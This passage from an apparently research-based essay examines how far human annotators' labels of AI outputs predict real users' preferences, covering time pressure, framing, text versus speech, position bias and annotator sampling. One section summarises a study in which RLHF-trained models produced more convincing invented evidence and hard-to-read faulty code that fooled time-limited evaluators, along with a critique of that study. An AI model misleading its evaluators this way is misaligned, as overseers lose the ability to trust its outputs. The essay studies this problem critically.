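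*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared hypothetical choices with real votes on Swiss citizenship. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities decided individual citizenship applications by secret ballot, and voters received a leaflet listing each applicant's age, origin, education and other characteristics. In 2014, the researchers asked 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities to judge invented applicants described by the same characteristics.

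The best-performing survey showed two applicants side by side in a table and let respondents accept or reject each. Its estimates of how much each characteristic affected decisions were, on average, within 2 percentage points of the effects in the real votes. Voters had been about 15 to 19 points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia than similar applicants from the Netherlands, and the survey reproduced this difference almost exactly. But it underestimated how often applicants were rejected overall, implying a rejection rate of 21% when the actual rate was 37%.

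Another version made respondents choose one of the two applicants, as most annotation tasks do. It was less accurate, with an average error of 4 points, and it exaggerated the advantage of being born in Switzerland by 21 points. The version that described a single applicant in a paragraph looked most like the real leaflets, but it was the worst in several respects for this population. It failed to detect a clear penalty for any country of origin.

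Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that effort explains the difference. In the single-paragraph version, 72% of respondents accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% in the side-by-side table. Accepting everyone is an easy way to finish a survey, and it shrinks the apparent effect of every characteristic towards zero. They didn't design the study to test this explanation, but it fits the pattern. This suggests that an annotation task can closely resemble real use and still produce poor labels if it doesn't hold people's attention.

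### Imagined dilemmas and imagined money

Moral choices may be more affected by the absence of real consequences. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) put 192 students, one at a time, in front of two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would get a painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Of another 83 students who only read a description of the situation, 34% said they would not press the button, but only 16% of those in the laboratory did not press it.

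In the 2018 Medical Xpress article *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations*, Bostyn suggested that people are free to choose the most socially acceptable answer when they don't have to live with the result. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate consequences from scrutiny, because the experimenter stayed in the room while students faced the real cages. The students also weren't fully convinced that there would be consequences, and on average put the chance that no shock would come at 55%.

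The study also tested whether students' answers to ten standard moral dilemmas predicted their choices about the shock. Each extra point on a five-point scale of willingness to harm one individual to save several multiplied the odds of redirecting the imagined shock by 2.14 and the real shock by 1.35, though the result for the real shock was not statistically significant. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behavior.

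Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that this conclusion requires a direct test of whether 2.14 and 1.35 differ, and found no significant difference. The study had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the comparison was too weak to settle the matter. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reported two later experiments in which 794 participants chose whether two of the researchers' assistants or a third would receive a real but minor electric shock. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted those choices. Hypothetical answers can therefore help predict individual choices, but in the mouse experiment the hypothetical and real rates differed by a factor of two.

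Choices about when to receive money show no such gap. Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2020), in *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, offered students in Seville 20 choices between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later, such as €10 today or €12 in a month. Some knew they would receive the outcome of one choice, and others knew the money was imaginary. In the ten choices between today and next month, both groups chose to wait 5.6 times on average. With only 120 students, the experiment could have missed a difference of about one choice in ten. But an experiment with 721 households in Nigeria also found no significant difference in the averages.

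The Nigerian result is less decisive than its size suggests. About 65% of participants took the earlier money in all ten short-term choices, which left little room for payment to make them more impatient. For the longer delays, hypothetical answers also varied significantly more than paid ones. Still, payment did not shift the average answer in either country, which is good evidence that people can report some preferences accurately without being paid. These were private choices between simple sums that are easy to compare. Brañas-Garza and colleagues warn against extending the result to choices involving risk or other people, and say that real money clearly matters when other people are involved.

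### Judging against the clock

Many annotation tasks are harder to take in at a glance. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators compared answers to programming questions from the point of view of an imaginary user. Several admitted skimming the longest responses and relying on rules of thumb. Pairs of annotators agreed 94% of the time on the original prompts, but 40% on longer versions that added the user's requirements. The samples were small, and the longer prompts were also more specific to someone else's needs, so length alone may not explain the drop.

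Wen and colleagues tested what happens when a model is trained against hurried judgment. In the reading task, 35 people recruited through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct. They could consult the passage and read a model's argument for one of the answers. They earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Each group judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF. The researchers had reference answers to the reading questions from people who worked without a time limit, and a much larger set of tests for the programs.

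| Task and training signal | Evaluators' errors, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved of their outputs more often. In the first row, evaluators did worse than a coin flip after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs than before RLHF, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

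Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in how Wen and colleagues trained the models (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts). The training program cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

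Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the setting based on Chatbot Arena votes, one of the original three, using full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models in the other two settings. Their result is strong evidence against the claim that ordinary RLHF produced the effect in that setting, since training puts less pressure on a model to give convincing wrong answers when it can find the right ones.

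The criticism mostly doesn't affect one finding. Even before RLHF, people who had the passage, a bonus for accuracy and three minutes accepted more than 40% of the model's wrong answers. The original study had no group with unlimited time, so it doesn't show how much the time limit contributed. But a bonus doesn't give annotators more time to check, and when they miss an error in those three minutes, they label the wrong answer as correct.

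### Going along with the task

Annotators may also give the answer they think the researcher or employer wants, which psychologists call experimenter demand. Some of this is deliberate, because annotation guidelines such as NVIDIA's tell people what to value, but the unwanted part is harder to isolate. The Swiss survey is somewhat reassuring because respondents penalized Turkish and Yugoslav applicants even though they might have wanted to appear unprejudiced.

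In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that annotators readily accept false information about their own choices. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to compare pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants detected only 9% of these 200 swaps, and many went on to justify the response they had rejected.

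Wu argues that experimenter demand can't explain this. But nine participants described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards despite not objecting to any during the task, as one would expect if they had noticed and gone along with it. Wu didn't vary what participants believed the researcher wanted, so the experiment doesn't measure how much demand contributed. The results suggest that many annotators aren't strongly committed to their choices, but don't show that the original choices were wrong. A user who asked for an email and got the wrong draft would have more reason to notice.

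Annotators' loosely held choices matter most when two responses are close. Wu trained reward models on an existing dataset after reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing the closest comparisons nearly destroyed the training signal, while reversing the clearest ones left it largely intact. Test questions whose answers are certain leave out these close comparisons.

### Handing the work to a language model

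An annotator can save even more time by asking a chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30–40% of crowdworkers rely on language models for writing tasks. The estimate dates from 2023, when the models were far weaker, and it doesn't cover annotators who only choose the better of two responses. It is most relevant to tasks that also require a written justification, such as NVIDIA's.

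Annotators have a considerable financial incentive to use a model in secret. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), annotators classified the moral arguments in social media posts about vaccination, and labels and explanations written by a model cut the time they needed by at least half. Those annotators had the researchers' permission, but anyone paid by the task could double their hourly earnings by doing the same without it.

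If annotators let a model choose for them, their labels record the model's preferences instead of their own. The usual checks may not reveal this, because a good model will pass easy test questions and annotators who use the same model will tend to agree. The model's labels may even be more accurate than a tired person's on factual questions, but on questions of taste they add no new information about what people like, which is what the annotators were hired to provide.

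### Which labels need consequences most

Annotators' labels are least likely to predict real use when a good judgment takes more work than the annotator's pay or time allows. An annotator may approve a contract summary that omits a cancellation fee, because finding the omission means reading the contract. The customer then learns of the fee when it appears on the bill. In *RLHS* (2025), people's satisfaction with a model trained on immediate feedback fell significantly once they learned how their decisions had turned out.

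Annotators' judgments may also predict real use poorly when requests are socially sensitive, for the reasons Levitt and List gave, although the evidence is less consistent. The students with the mice behaved differently when the choice seemed real, but the Swiss respondents showed much the same prejudices as voters. Annotators might likewise identify which features make a response to an embarrassing question more appealing but misjudge how many users would accept it.

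Low pay and the absence of consequences should least affect judgments about what is visible on the page. An annotator can decide which of two birthday messages is warmer just by reading both, so a small bonus for attention may be enough. To get a reliable judgment of the contract summary, the company would have to pay an annotator for the hour it takes to read the contract, or wait to see whether the bill matches the summary.

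## How the question, the interface and the setting change the judgment

An annotator who has a full hour to read a contract may still give an AI summary of it a label that predicts little about real use, because the label also depends on the question. "Does the summary leave anything out?" prompts the annotator to look for omissions, while "Would you sign based on this summary?" is closer to what the customer has to decide. The way the company displays the summary can also change the answer, as can the fact that the annotator never asked for it.

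### Describing something and judging it

A social media company that wants a model to remove obscene comments could ask annotators whether each comment breaks its rule against obscene language. Or it could ask only whether the comment contains obscene language, then apply the rule itself. Logically, both methods should flag the same comments. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four invented codes, covering office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum.

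Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The team used 2,000 photographs or short texts for each code. In the descriptive condition, 20 people per item said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. The team counted a violation if a person found any of the three features. In the normative condition, 20 other people read the code and said whether the item broke it.

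The descriptive answers produced 15 to 20 percentage points more violations for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points more for clothing and comments. The gap was widest for debatable items. The two groups differed significantly on 38% of all meals, but on 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone. Telling the descriptive group what the judgment was for, such as deciding whether clothes would suit an office, did not close the gap. But part of the gap may arise because three yes-or-no questions give a person three chances to say yes by mistake. Someone who wrongly reports an absent feature 5% of the time would flag 14% of harmless items (1 − 0.95³). For 11 of the 12 individual features, people were also more likely to report the feature in the descriptive condition.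 This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because someone who has just said that a meal breaks no rule has little reason to then report that it is full of sugar.

The team also trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on new items, using the normative verdicts as the correct answers. Models trained on descriptions were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. The drop in accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. This test favors normative labels by design, but it suits the social media company, whose moderators have to decide whether to remove a comment. The descriptive task is less like that decision, so the company should ask annotators whether a comment breaks the rule.

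Chatbot users usually judge something broader, such as whether a response helped, and a broad question can miss something the developer needs to know. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 respond to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or wanted advice. The model endorsed the writer's view of who was to blame more often when told to act as a friend than when told to act as a therapist. Ordinary raters found the two kinds of response about equally helpful. Even when they looked specifically for endorsement, their majority judgment caught only 60% of the cases that two clinically trained annotators had both identified.

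Adding more questions may not help if annotators answer them all from one overall impression. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had 124 crowdworkers rate conversations with a recommendation system on 18 qualities, including accuracy, usefulness and rapport. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, which psychologists call a halo effect.

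### Two responses or one

Most users see one response at a time. An annotator who sees two recipes side by side may notice that only one gives the oven temperature, while a user who sees only the incomplete recipe might not notice until they need to set the oven. Side-by-side comparison is therefore less like ordinary use, although it may reveal real faults.

Annotators may also compare the responses with each other more than with the request. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked annotators' mouse movements to see what they read. Annotators reread a response in about half of the trials, usually the one they went on to choose, but rarely went back to the prompt. Users have less need to reread their prompt, because they know what they wanted.

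Scoring one response at a time is closer to real use than comparing responses side by side, but people apply scales differently, and one person's 4 may be another's 3. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) compared the scores users gave their own conversations with experts' side-by-side choices for 403 pairs of conversations. The experts disagreed with the users' scores for about a third of the pairs. The disagreement rate was 45% when the two scores differed by one point on the five-point scale, close to the 50% expected by chance, and 16% when they differed by four points. Both the judges and the format differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the disagreement.

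It also matters whether annotators can call a tie. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators comparing two conversations could answer "about the same", and did so in 22% of ratings. On a scale without ties, such as NVIDIA's, annotators with no preference still have to choose one option, so a recorded slight preference may not reflect a real one.

### Reading and listening

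Developers often train voice assistants on preference data collected on written responses, after converting the text to speech. They assume that people like the same responses in both forms. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses, and had software read the responses aloud. About nine people scored each written response from 1 to 100, and about nine others scored each spoken one.

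The average scores were fairly reliable, at 0.74 for text and 0.81 for speech, where 1 is perfect. But the same response won in both text and speech for only 53 of the 100 prompts, close to the 50 or so expected by chance.

Some of that disagreement is noise. The reliability figures are for scores of single responses, and the difference between two scores is usually less reliable than either score. If r is the reliability of the scores and c is the correlation between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the reliability of the difference is roughly (r − c) / (1 − c). With r = 0.74 and c = 0.5, that is 0.48. If people's true preferences were identical in text and speech, and scores followed a bell curve, the same response should win in both on about 68% of prompts when c is 0.5 and about 78% when c is zero. With 100 prompts, the margin of error around 53% is about ten points, so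 noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The researchers' statistical model also indicates that speech changed preferences, but in different directions for different prompts. The preferred response differed between text and speech for 68% of prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, compared with 35% of the others. Listeners more often explained their choices with words like "user" and "help", while readers more often mentioned "detail". Longer responses got higher scores whether read or heard, but the effect was about 40% larger in text, perhaps because listeners can't skim. The experiment doesn't show whether readers preferred padding or useful content.

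Reading is clearly less like real use of a voice assistant than listening is, and these results suggest that labels from readers would poorly predict which spoken response people prefer. The listening task was also somewhat artificial, because participants had to hear every response to the end the first time, whereas someone using an assistant while driving could interrupt it.

Broukhim and colleagues also found that people scored the response presented second a few points higher, whether they saw or heard the responses. Randomizing the order stops this from favoring either response on average, but each annotator's choice still partly reflects which response came second.

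A developer can also estimate the effect of order and subtract it. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, did this in a study of advertisements in chatbot answers. Leaving ties aside, their model is the Bradley–Terry formula with one extra term:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + δ)

Here δ is the advantage of appearing as Version A. If δ is 0.2, a response shown as Version A wins 55% of comparisons with an equally good one. A model like this one can correct for the effect of order in the average over many choices, but not in a single choice. Broukhim and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers can't adjust simple choices for order afterwards, and recommend collecting scores.

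The problem remains when language models replace human annotators. Ai and colleagues had eight leading models judge the same comparisons twice, swapping the versions the second time. Even the most consistent model gave contradictory judgments in about a quarter of cases.

### An advertisement with and without its label

LLMAdBench mainly tested where people would rather see an advertisement. Ai and colleagues took 258 chatbot conversations, matched each with a short ad, and inserted it before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Annotators compared these placements in pairs. In one condition the ad carried a "Sponsored" label, and in the other it blended into the answer. The scores below are based on annotators' overall preferences and add up to 1 in each column. Each would be 0.25 if people didn't care about placement.

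| Position of the ad | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Early in the answer | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Late in the answer | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The label reversed the order of the top two positions. Ignoring ties, an ad late in the answer beats one after the answer about 56% of the time without a label and 41% of the time with one. A company that tested placements on unlabeled mock-ups and added the label only at launch would probably choose the wrong position.

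The unlabeled condition also differs from real use. One question asked which version made the ad easier to notice, so annotators knew there was an ad, while a real user might read an unlabeled ad as part of the answer. Annotators also saw two copies of the same answer that differed in little except the ad's position, which drew attention to the ad. A user would see only one copy. Annotators said which ad they would click if they had to click one, but actual clicks, which are advertisers' main concern, were not recorded.

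### The person who asked and the person who reads the transcript

Companies and researchers often hire outsiders to estimate how satisfied a user was. For *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), 40 annotators read 6,800 conversations and supplied the "user satisfaction" labels. A few studies have collected ratings from both users and outsiders, so the outsiders' estimates can be checked against the users' own ratings.

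In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), eight people used Amazon's Alexa to pursue 30 set goals. For half of the goals they rated each response by itself, and for the other half they rated the interaction so far. Annotators then rated the same turns. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers chatted with GPT-4o or Llama about an emotional experience or a topic from Wikipedia. Three outsiders then rated each of 96 conversations as if they were the user.

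| What people rated | Correlation between user and outsiders | Agreement among outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| A single Alexa response | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| The interaction with Alexa so far | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| A chat about a Wikipedia topic | 0.35 | below 0.25 |
| A chat about an emotional experience | 0.14 | below 0.25 |

The last column contains two different statistics, but both are close to zero when outsiders barely agree. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), apparently a later report of the Alexa study, gives 0.32 instead of 0.36.

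An outsider can often tell whether a single response did what the user asked, but whole conversations are much harder to judge. But these studies are small. With 50 emotional conversations, a measured correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.40. The outsiders in Numaya and colleagues' study also agreed so little with one another that noise could explain much of why they disagreed with the users.

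*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022) shows that removing this noise may not be enough. Over 45 days, 51 people at a Chinese university brought their own questions to a search assistant, played by another person, and rated the conversations. Outsiders in groups of three then tried to rate the conversations from the user's point of view. At first they agreed with one another less than chance would predict, with a kappa of −0.13. After they reviewed their answers and discussed the remaining differences, kappa rose to 0.96. But they got no better at predicting the user's ratings. When the same user had rated two conversations differently, the outsiders' ratings put them in the right order 71% of the time, both before and after the review and discussion.

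Chu and colleagues examined 33 conversations where the user's and the outsider's ratings were at least two grades apart on a five-grade scale. In 29 of them, the user was less satisfied. Eight of these users thought the answers were too short, and three thought they were too long. Two complained about slow replies, which are easy to overlook in a transcript. Chatbots reply faster and at greater length than a person typing, so the complaints would probably differ today, but outsiders would still have to guess how much detail the user needed. Annotators in *From Feelings to Metrics* had similar difficulty judging on behalf of an imaginary programmer, because they didn't always understand the technical preferences they were supposed to apply.

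Expertise can widen the gap between annotators' judgments and users' own reports. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), people who had sought emotional support reported how understood and cared for they felt. Crowdworkers' ratings matched these reports modestly (a median kappa of 0.33), and trained experts' ratings hardly at all (0.11). This may be because support seekers mostly used the top of the scale, and because experts assess how well someone communicated empathy rather than how the other person felt. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), some users of an exercise-coaching chatbot gave their highest empathy ratings to the version that the researchers considered plainly the least empathetic. Users are by definition right about how they feel, but Chi and colleagues' clinically trained annotators are better judges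 of whether a response endorses a distorted account of a quarrel.

Outsiders may do better at predicting average scores. Broukhim and colleagues compared their readers' scores with those that PRISM's participants had given the same responses in their own conversations. The averages differed by 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. This suggests that readers weren't systematically harsher or kinder than the original participants, though it doesn't show that the two groups liked the same responses. People who listened to the responses instead of reading them scored them about 7 points higher than the original participants had.

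### A single turn or the whole conversation

Although outsiders judged single turns more accurately in the Alexa results, splitting conversations into turns can hide what shapes users' overall impressions, which are not simple averages of their turns. In *SENSE-7* (2025), people rated the empathy of an AI agent during and after 695 of their own conversations, which averaged ten turns. Those who had experienced a poor turn gave overall ratings 1.14 standard deviations lower. If one turn in a ten-turn conversation is poor, an annotator who sees a single randomly chosen turn would miss it nine times in ten.

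Chu and colleagues tried to estimate users' overall satisfaction with a conversation from ratings of its individual turns. They tested each method on pairs of conversations by the same user, one satisfying and one not. Outsiders' ratings of whole conversations identified the satisfying one 65% of the time. Combining outsiders' turn-by-turn ratings with information about when users ended the conversation raised this to 70%. Using just the median of users' own turn ratings raised it to 86%. Having users rate the turns themselves helped far more than refining the outsiders' ratings, although some of the advantage may arise because the same person gave both the turn ratings and the overall one.

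PRISM and *SENSE-7* both have participants judge their own conversations, so they don't have to guess what somebody else wanted. But the participants are talking to the model because a researcher asked them to, so they are still not ordinary users. In *SENSE-7*, people who gave higher empathy ratings were more likely to say they would use the agent again for the same task (a correlation of 0.60), but the study did not measure whether they did.

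## Which people and which prompts are sampled

PRISM and *SENSE-7* let people judge their own conversations, but researchers still decided whom to recruit and what to ask them to talk about. Every set of labels depends on these two selections, of people and of prompts. If model X does better with some people and some requests than with others, its overall result depends on how many of each end up in the sample:

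share of comparisons X wins = Σ (cell's share of the sample) × (X's win rate in that cell)

A cell here is a type of person making a type of request, such as a retired teacher asking for a recipe. The same formula gives X's win rate among users when each cell's share of the sample is replaced by its share among users. If those shares differ, the overall winner in the sample can be the wrong one for users even when the labels are right in every cell, as in the earlier example of code and letters.

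### Who gets hired

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, 14 were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 17 had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each. Most comparisons got a label from only one contractor.

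Candidate annotators first had to pass a screening test. OpenAI's researchers flagged sensitive text and ranked responses themselves, then favored candidates whose judgments matched theirs, using a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. They also graded how well candidates answered delicate prompts and asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitivities they felt able to judge.

A cutoff like this can remove a minority almost entirely. Imagine that 70% of candidates share the researchers' taste and agree with them on 80% of comparisons, while the other 30% have different taste and agree on 60%. On a 40-question test with a pass mark of 75%, about 84% of the first group pass and about 4% of the second. The second group then makes up about 2% of the annotators instead of 30%.

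OpenAI's figures don't suggest that screening left only contractors with the same taste. The screened contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, while contractors from the same vendors who hadn't taken the screening test agreed 77% of the time. If screening had had that effect, the screened group should have agreed more, unless it had harder comparisons to judge.

Training and supervision can also bring annotators' judgments closer to the researchers'. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the early summarization experiment with only 46% agreement between annotators and researchers offered four options at a time, so chance agreement would be 25%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) compared two summaries at a time, and its annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another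 (73%). That is a good result if annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgment, but it doesn't show that either group agrees with users.

It also doesn't help to have the same pool of annotators label the training data and test the finished model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls this "perilous" because training rewards a model for exploiting quirks in how those people label.

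Readers of a published study often can't tell how its annotators differ from users. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. The papers frequently reported how annotators were recruited and how much material they labeled, but often left out their pay, language proficiency and demographics, especially when the annotators were evaluating a model.

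Some newer datasets use annotators from a much wider range of people than OpenAI recruited in 2022. NVIDIA's annotators came from 77 countries and regions. Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each country. But a balanced sample still contains only people who were willing to take part. The participants in *RealityTest* (2026), a dataset of the ways people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI, all came through Prolific. According to its documentation, they are active internet users who picked the task themselves and did it for an hourly wage.

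### Careless annotators and unrepresentative ones

The choice of recruitment platform also affects how much attention annotators pay. In *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021) gave the same four economic games to students in a laboratory, people on Prolific, and people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In two of the games, one option was "dominated", meaning it was worse whatever the other player did. In one of these, the better option paid $17 instead of $16 if the partner cooperated and $12 instead of $10 if the partner didn't. It also always increased the two players' combined earnings, so neither a selfish nor a generous person had a reason to refuse it.

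| | Laboratory | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 74 | 385 | 548 |
| Cost per participant | $22.08 | $4.36 | $3.01 |
| Made at least one dominated choice | 10.8% | 12.2% | 36.9% |
| Estimated to be ignoring the payoffs | 14% | 19% | 60% |

The last row is higher because someone who picks at random in both games will avoid the dominated option a quarter of the time. Although the online participants in the table had all passed a comprehension quiz, 48% of the MTurk group chose the dominated option at least once when the researchers listed it first.

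MTurk had looked better a decade earlier, when *The Online Laboratory* (Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser, 2010) replicated three classic experiments there. The pool may have deteriorated since, as Gupta and colleagues suspect. But the two results could both hold even if it hasn't, because Horton and colleagues were testing whether known effects appeared at all, and a large sample can show an effect, or the correct ranking of two models, despite a lot of random error.

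Attentive annotators can mislead a developer more than careless ones if they don't represent the system's users. Prolific's participants were almost as careful as the students, but they behaved differently. In the other two games, players earned more by betraying a cooperative partner. When the researchers reduced that gain, students cooperated more, while the Prolific group hardly changed its behavior. A quiz or an attention check would not reveal this kind of difference, and collecting more labels from the same platform would make the estimate more precise without correcting for it.

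### How much people differ

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to find out how much it matters who gives the feedback. They recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific. These included samples of about 300 people each in Britain and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many Prolific members wouldn't dominate the sample. The sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people.

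PRISM participants completed a survey about their background and values, then held six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something important to them and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model they rated highest. The researchers told the models to keep answers under about 50 words, so the ratings are a poor guide to how people judge long responses.

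Model rankings varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model seven places higher in Africa. These shifts are among the largest in the study, and some of the variation must be noise, because the rankings also changed considerably between random samples of 100 participants.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups choose one model for everybody. A model chosen by 100 American men tended to suit the US sample less well than one chosen by 100 representative Americans. A model chosen by 100 white Americans was, if anything, slightly better for the US sample on average, but worse for non-white participants. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite when it appeared alongside three other randomly selected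 models.

Two years later, 530 of the participants returned for *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had trained one model on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings and another that also adapted to each person's past ratings. In blind comparisons, participants preferred both to the original model, but personalization added surprisingly little to the pooled ratings. This suggests that a diverse group's ratings can serve its individual members fairly well. Everyone who judged the new models had also contributed to the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that the ratings would serve other people.

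*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), part of Prolific's HUMAINE project, is the largest study of group differences. Prolific sells access to research participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters. The study recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States. Participants sent the same messages to two unnamed models and then said which was better. Across 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

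A later report on the project, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, covers 51 models and data up to June 2026. It finds that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in people's judgments, yet some models rank three or four places higher in one country than in the other. Both can be true because a small difference in votes can change a ranking. Suppose half of voters are British and half are American, and a model wins 52% of British votes and 48% of American votes against a rival. Nationality then explains less than 0.2% of the variation in individual votes, but the model wins in Britain and loses in the US. When many models are nearly tied, differences this small can move a model several places.

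The 1% figure also makes Prolific's commercial interest less of a worry. Prolific sells samples sorted by demographics, so it has little to gain from reporting that demographics don't explain much.

### Where the prompts come from

Early on, OpenAI's contractors also had to write prompts, because customers rarely sent its older models the kind of instructions the team needed. By the time OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model, customers had supplied about 80% of the 33,207 training prompts and contractors the rest. In the data for an earlier training stage, contractors' prompts had a median length of 324 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 67 for customers' prompts, partly because OpenAI had asked contractors to include worked examples in some prompts.

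Even the customer prompts covered only part of customers' use. They came from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, and OpenAI excluded requests from products that customers had already launched. During much of the project, customers came off a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees. The team also dropped prompts that began with the same long stretch of text and kept at most 200 per user. These steps make training data more varied, but they distort a forecast of what users will prefer. If 5,000 people a day send nearly the same request, a sample used for forecasting should contain it often.

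Public collections of real conversations have similar limits. Kirk and colleagues note that several of the best-known ones come from visitors to Hugging Face, where developers share models, and lean towards programming and other practical tasks.

Researchers can instead let participants talk about whatever they like, as HUMAINE does. A language model classified 71.5% of those conversations as requests for information, 10.5% as requests for personal advice and 2.4% as requests for technical help. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9%. These proportions probably understate how often people use language models for practical work, because someone who signs up for a task of about 15 minutes is unlikely to bring code to debug or a contract to review. In PRISM's 2023 survey, 37% of people who answered a question about their own use of language models mentioned professional work and 27% mentioned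 programming. These are percentages of people rather than conversations, so they aren't directly comparable with HUMAINE's.

The mix of prompts can change which model wins. In PRISM, a small open model called Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly when people could ask anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite. OpenAI's GPT models also did significantly worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, where programming and other tasks are more common. The two projects also had different participants and incentives, so the prompts may not fully explain that gap.

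Annotators' choices also depend on which responses they are shown. To someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss", a model might offer religious comfort or secular advice. If all the candidate responses are secular, annotators can't show a preference for religious comfort. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on everyday prompts and found that 60–80% of sets of four responses from the same model contained none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that emphasized economic and physical security. In their separate survey of 15,000 people in five countries, many participants preferred such responses. Recruiting more representative annotators would not solve this problem, but asking a model to write four responses with different values raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%.

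### The users who click

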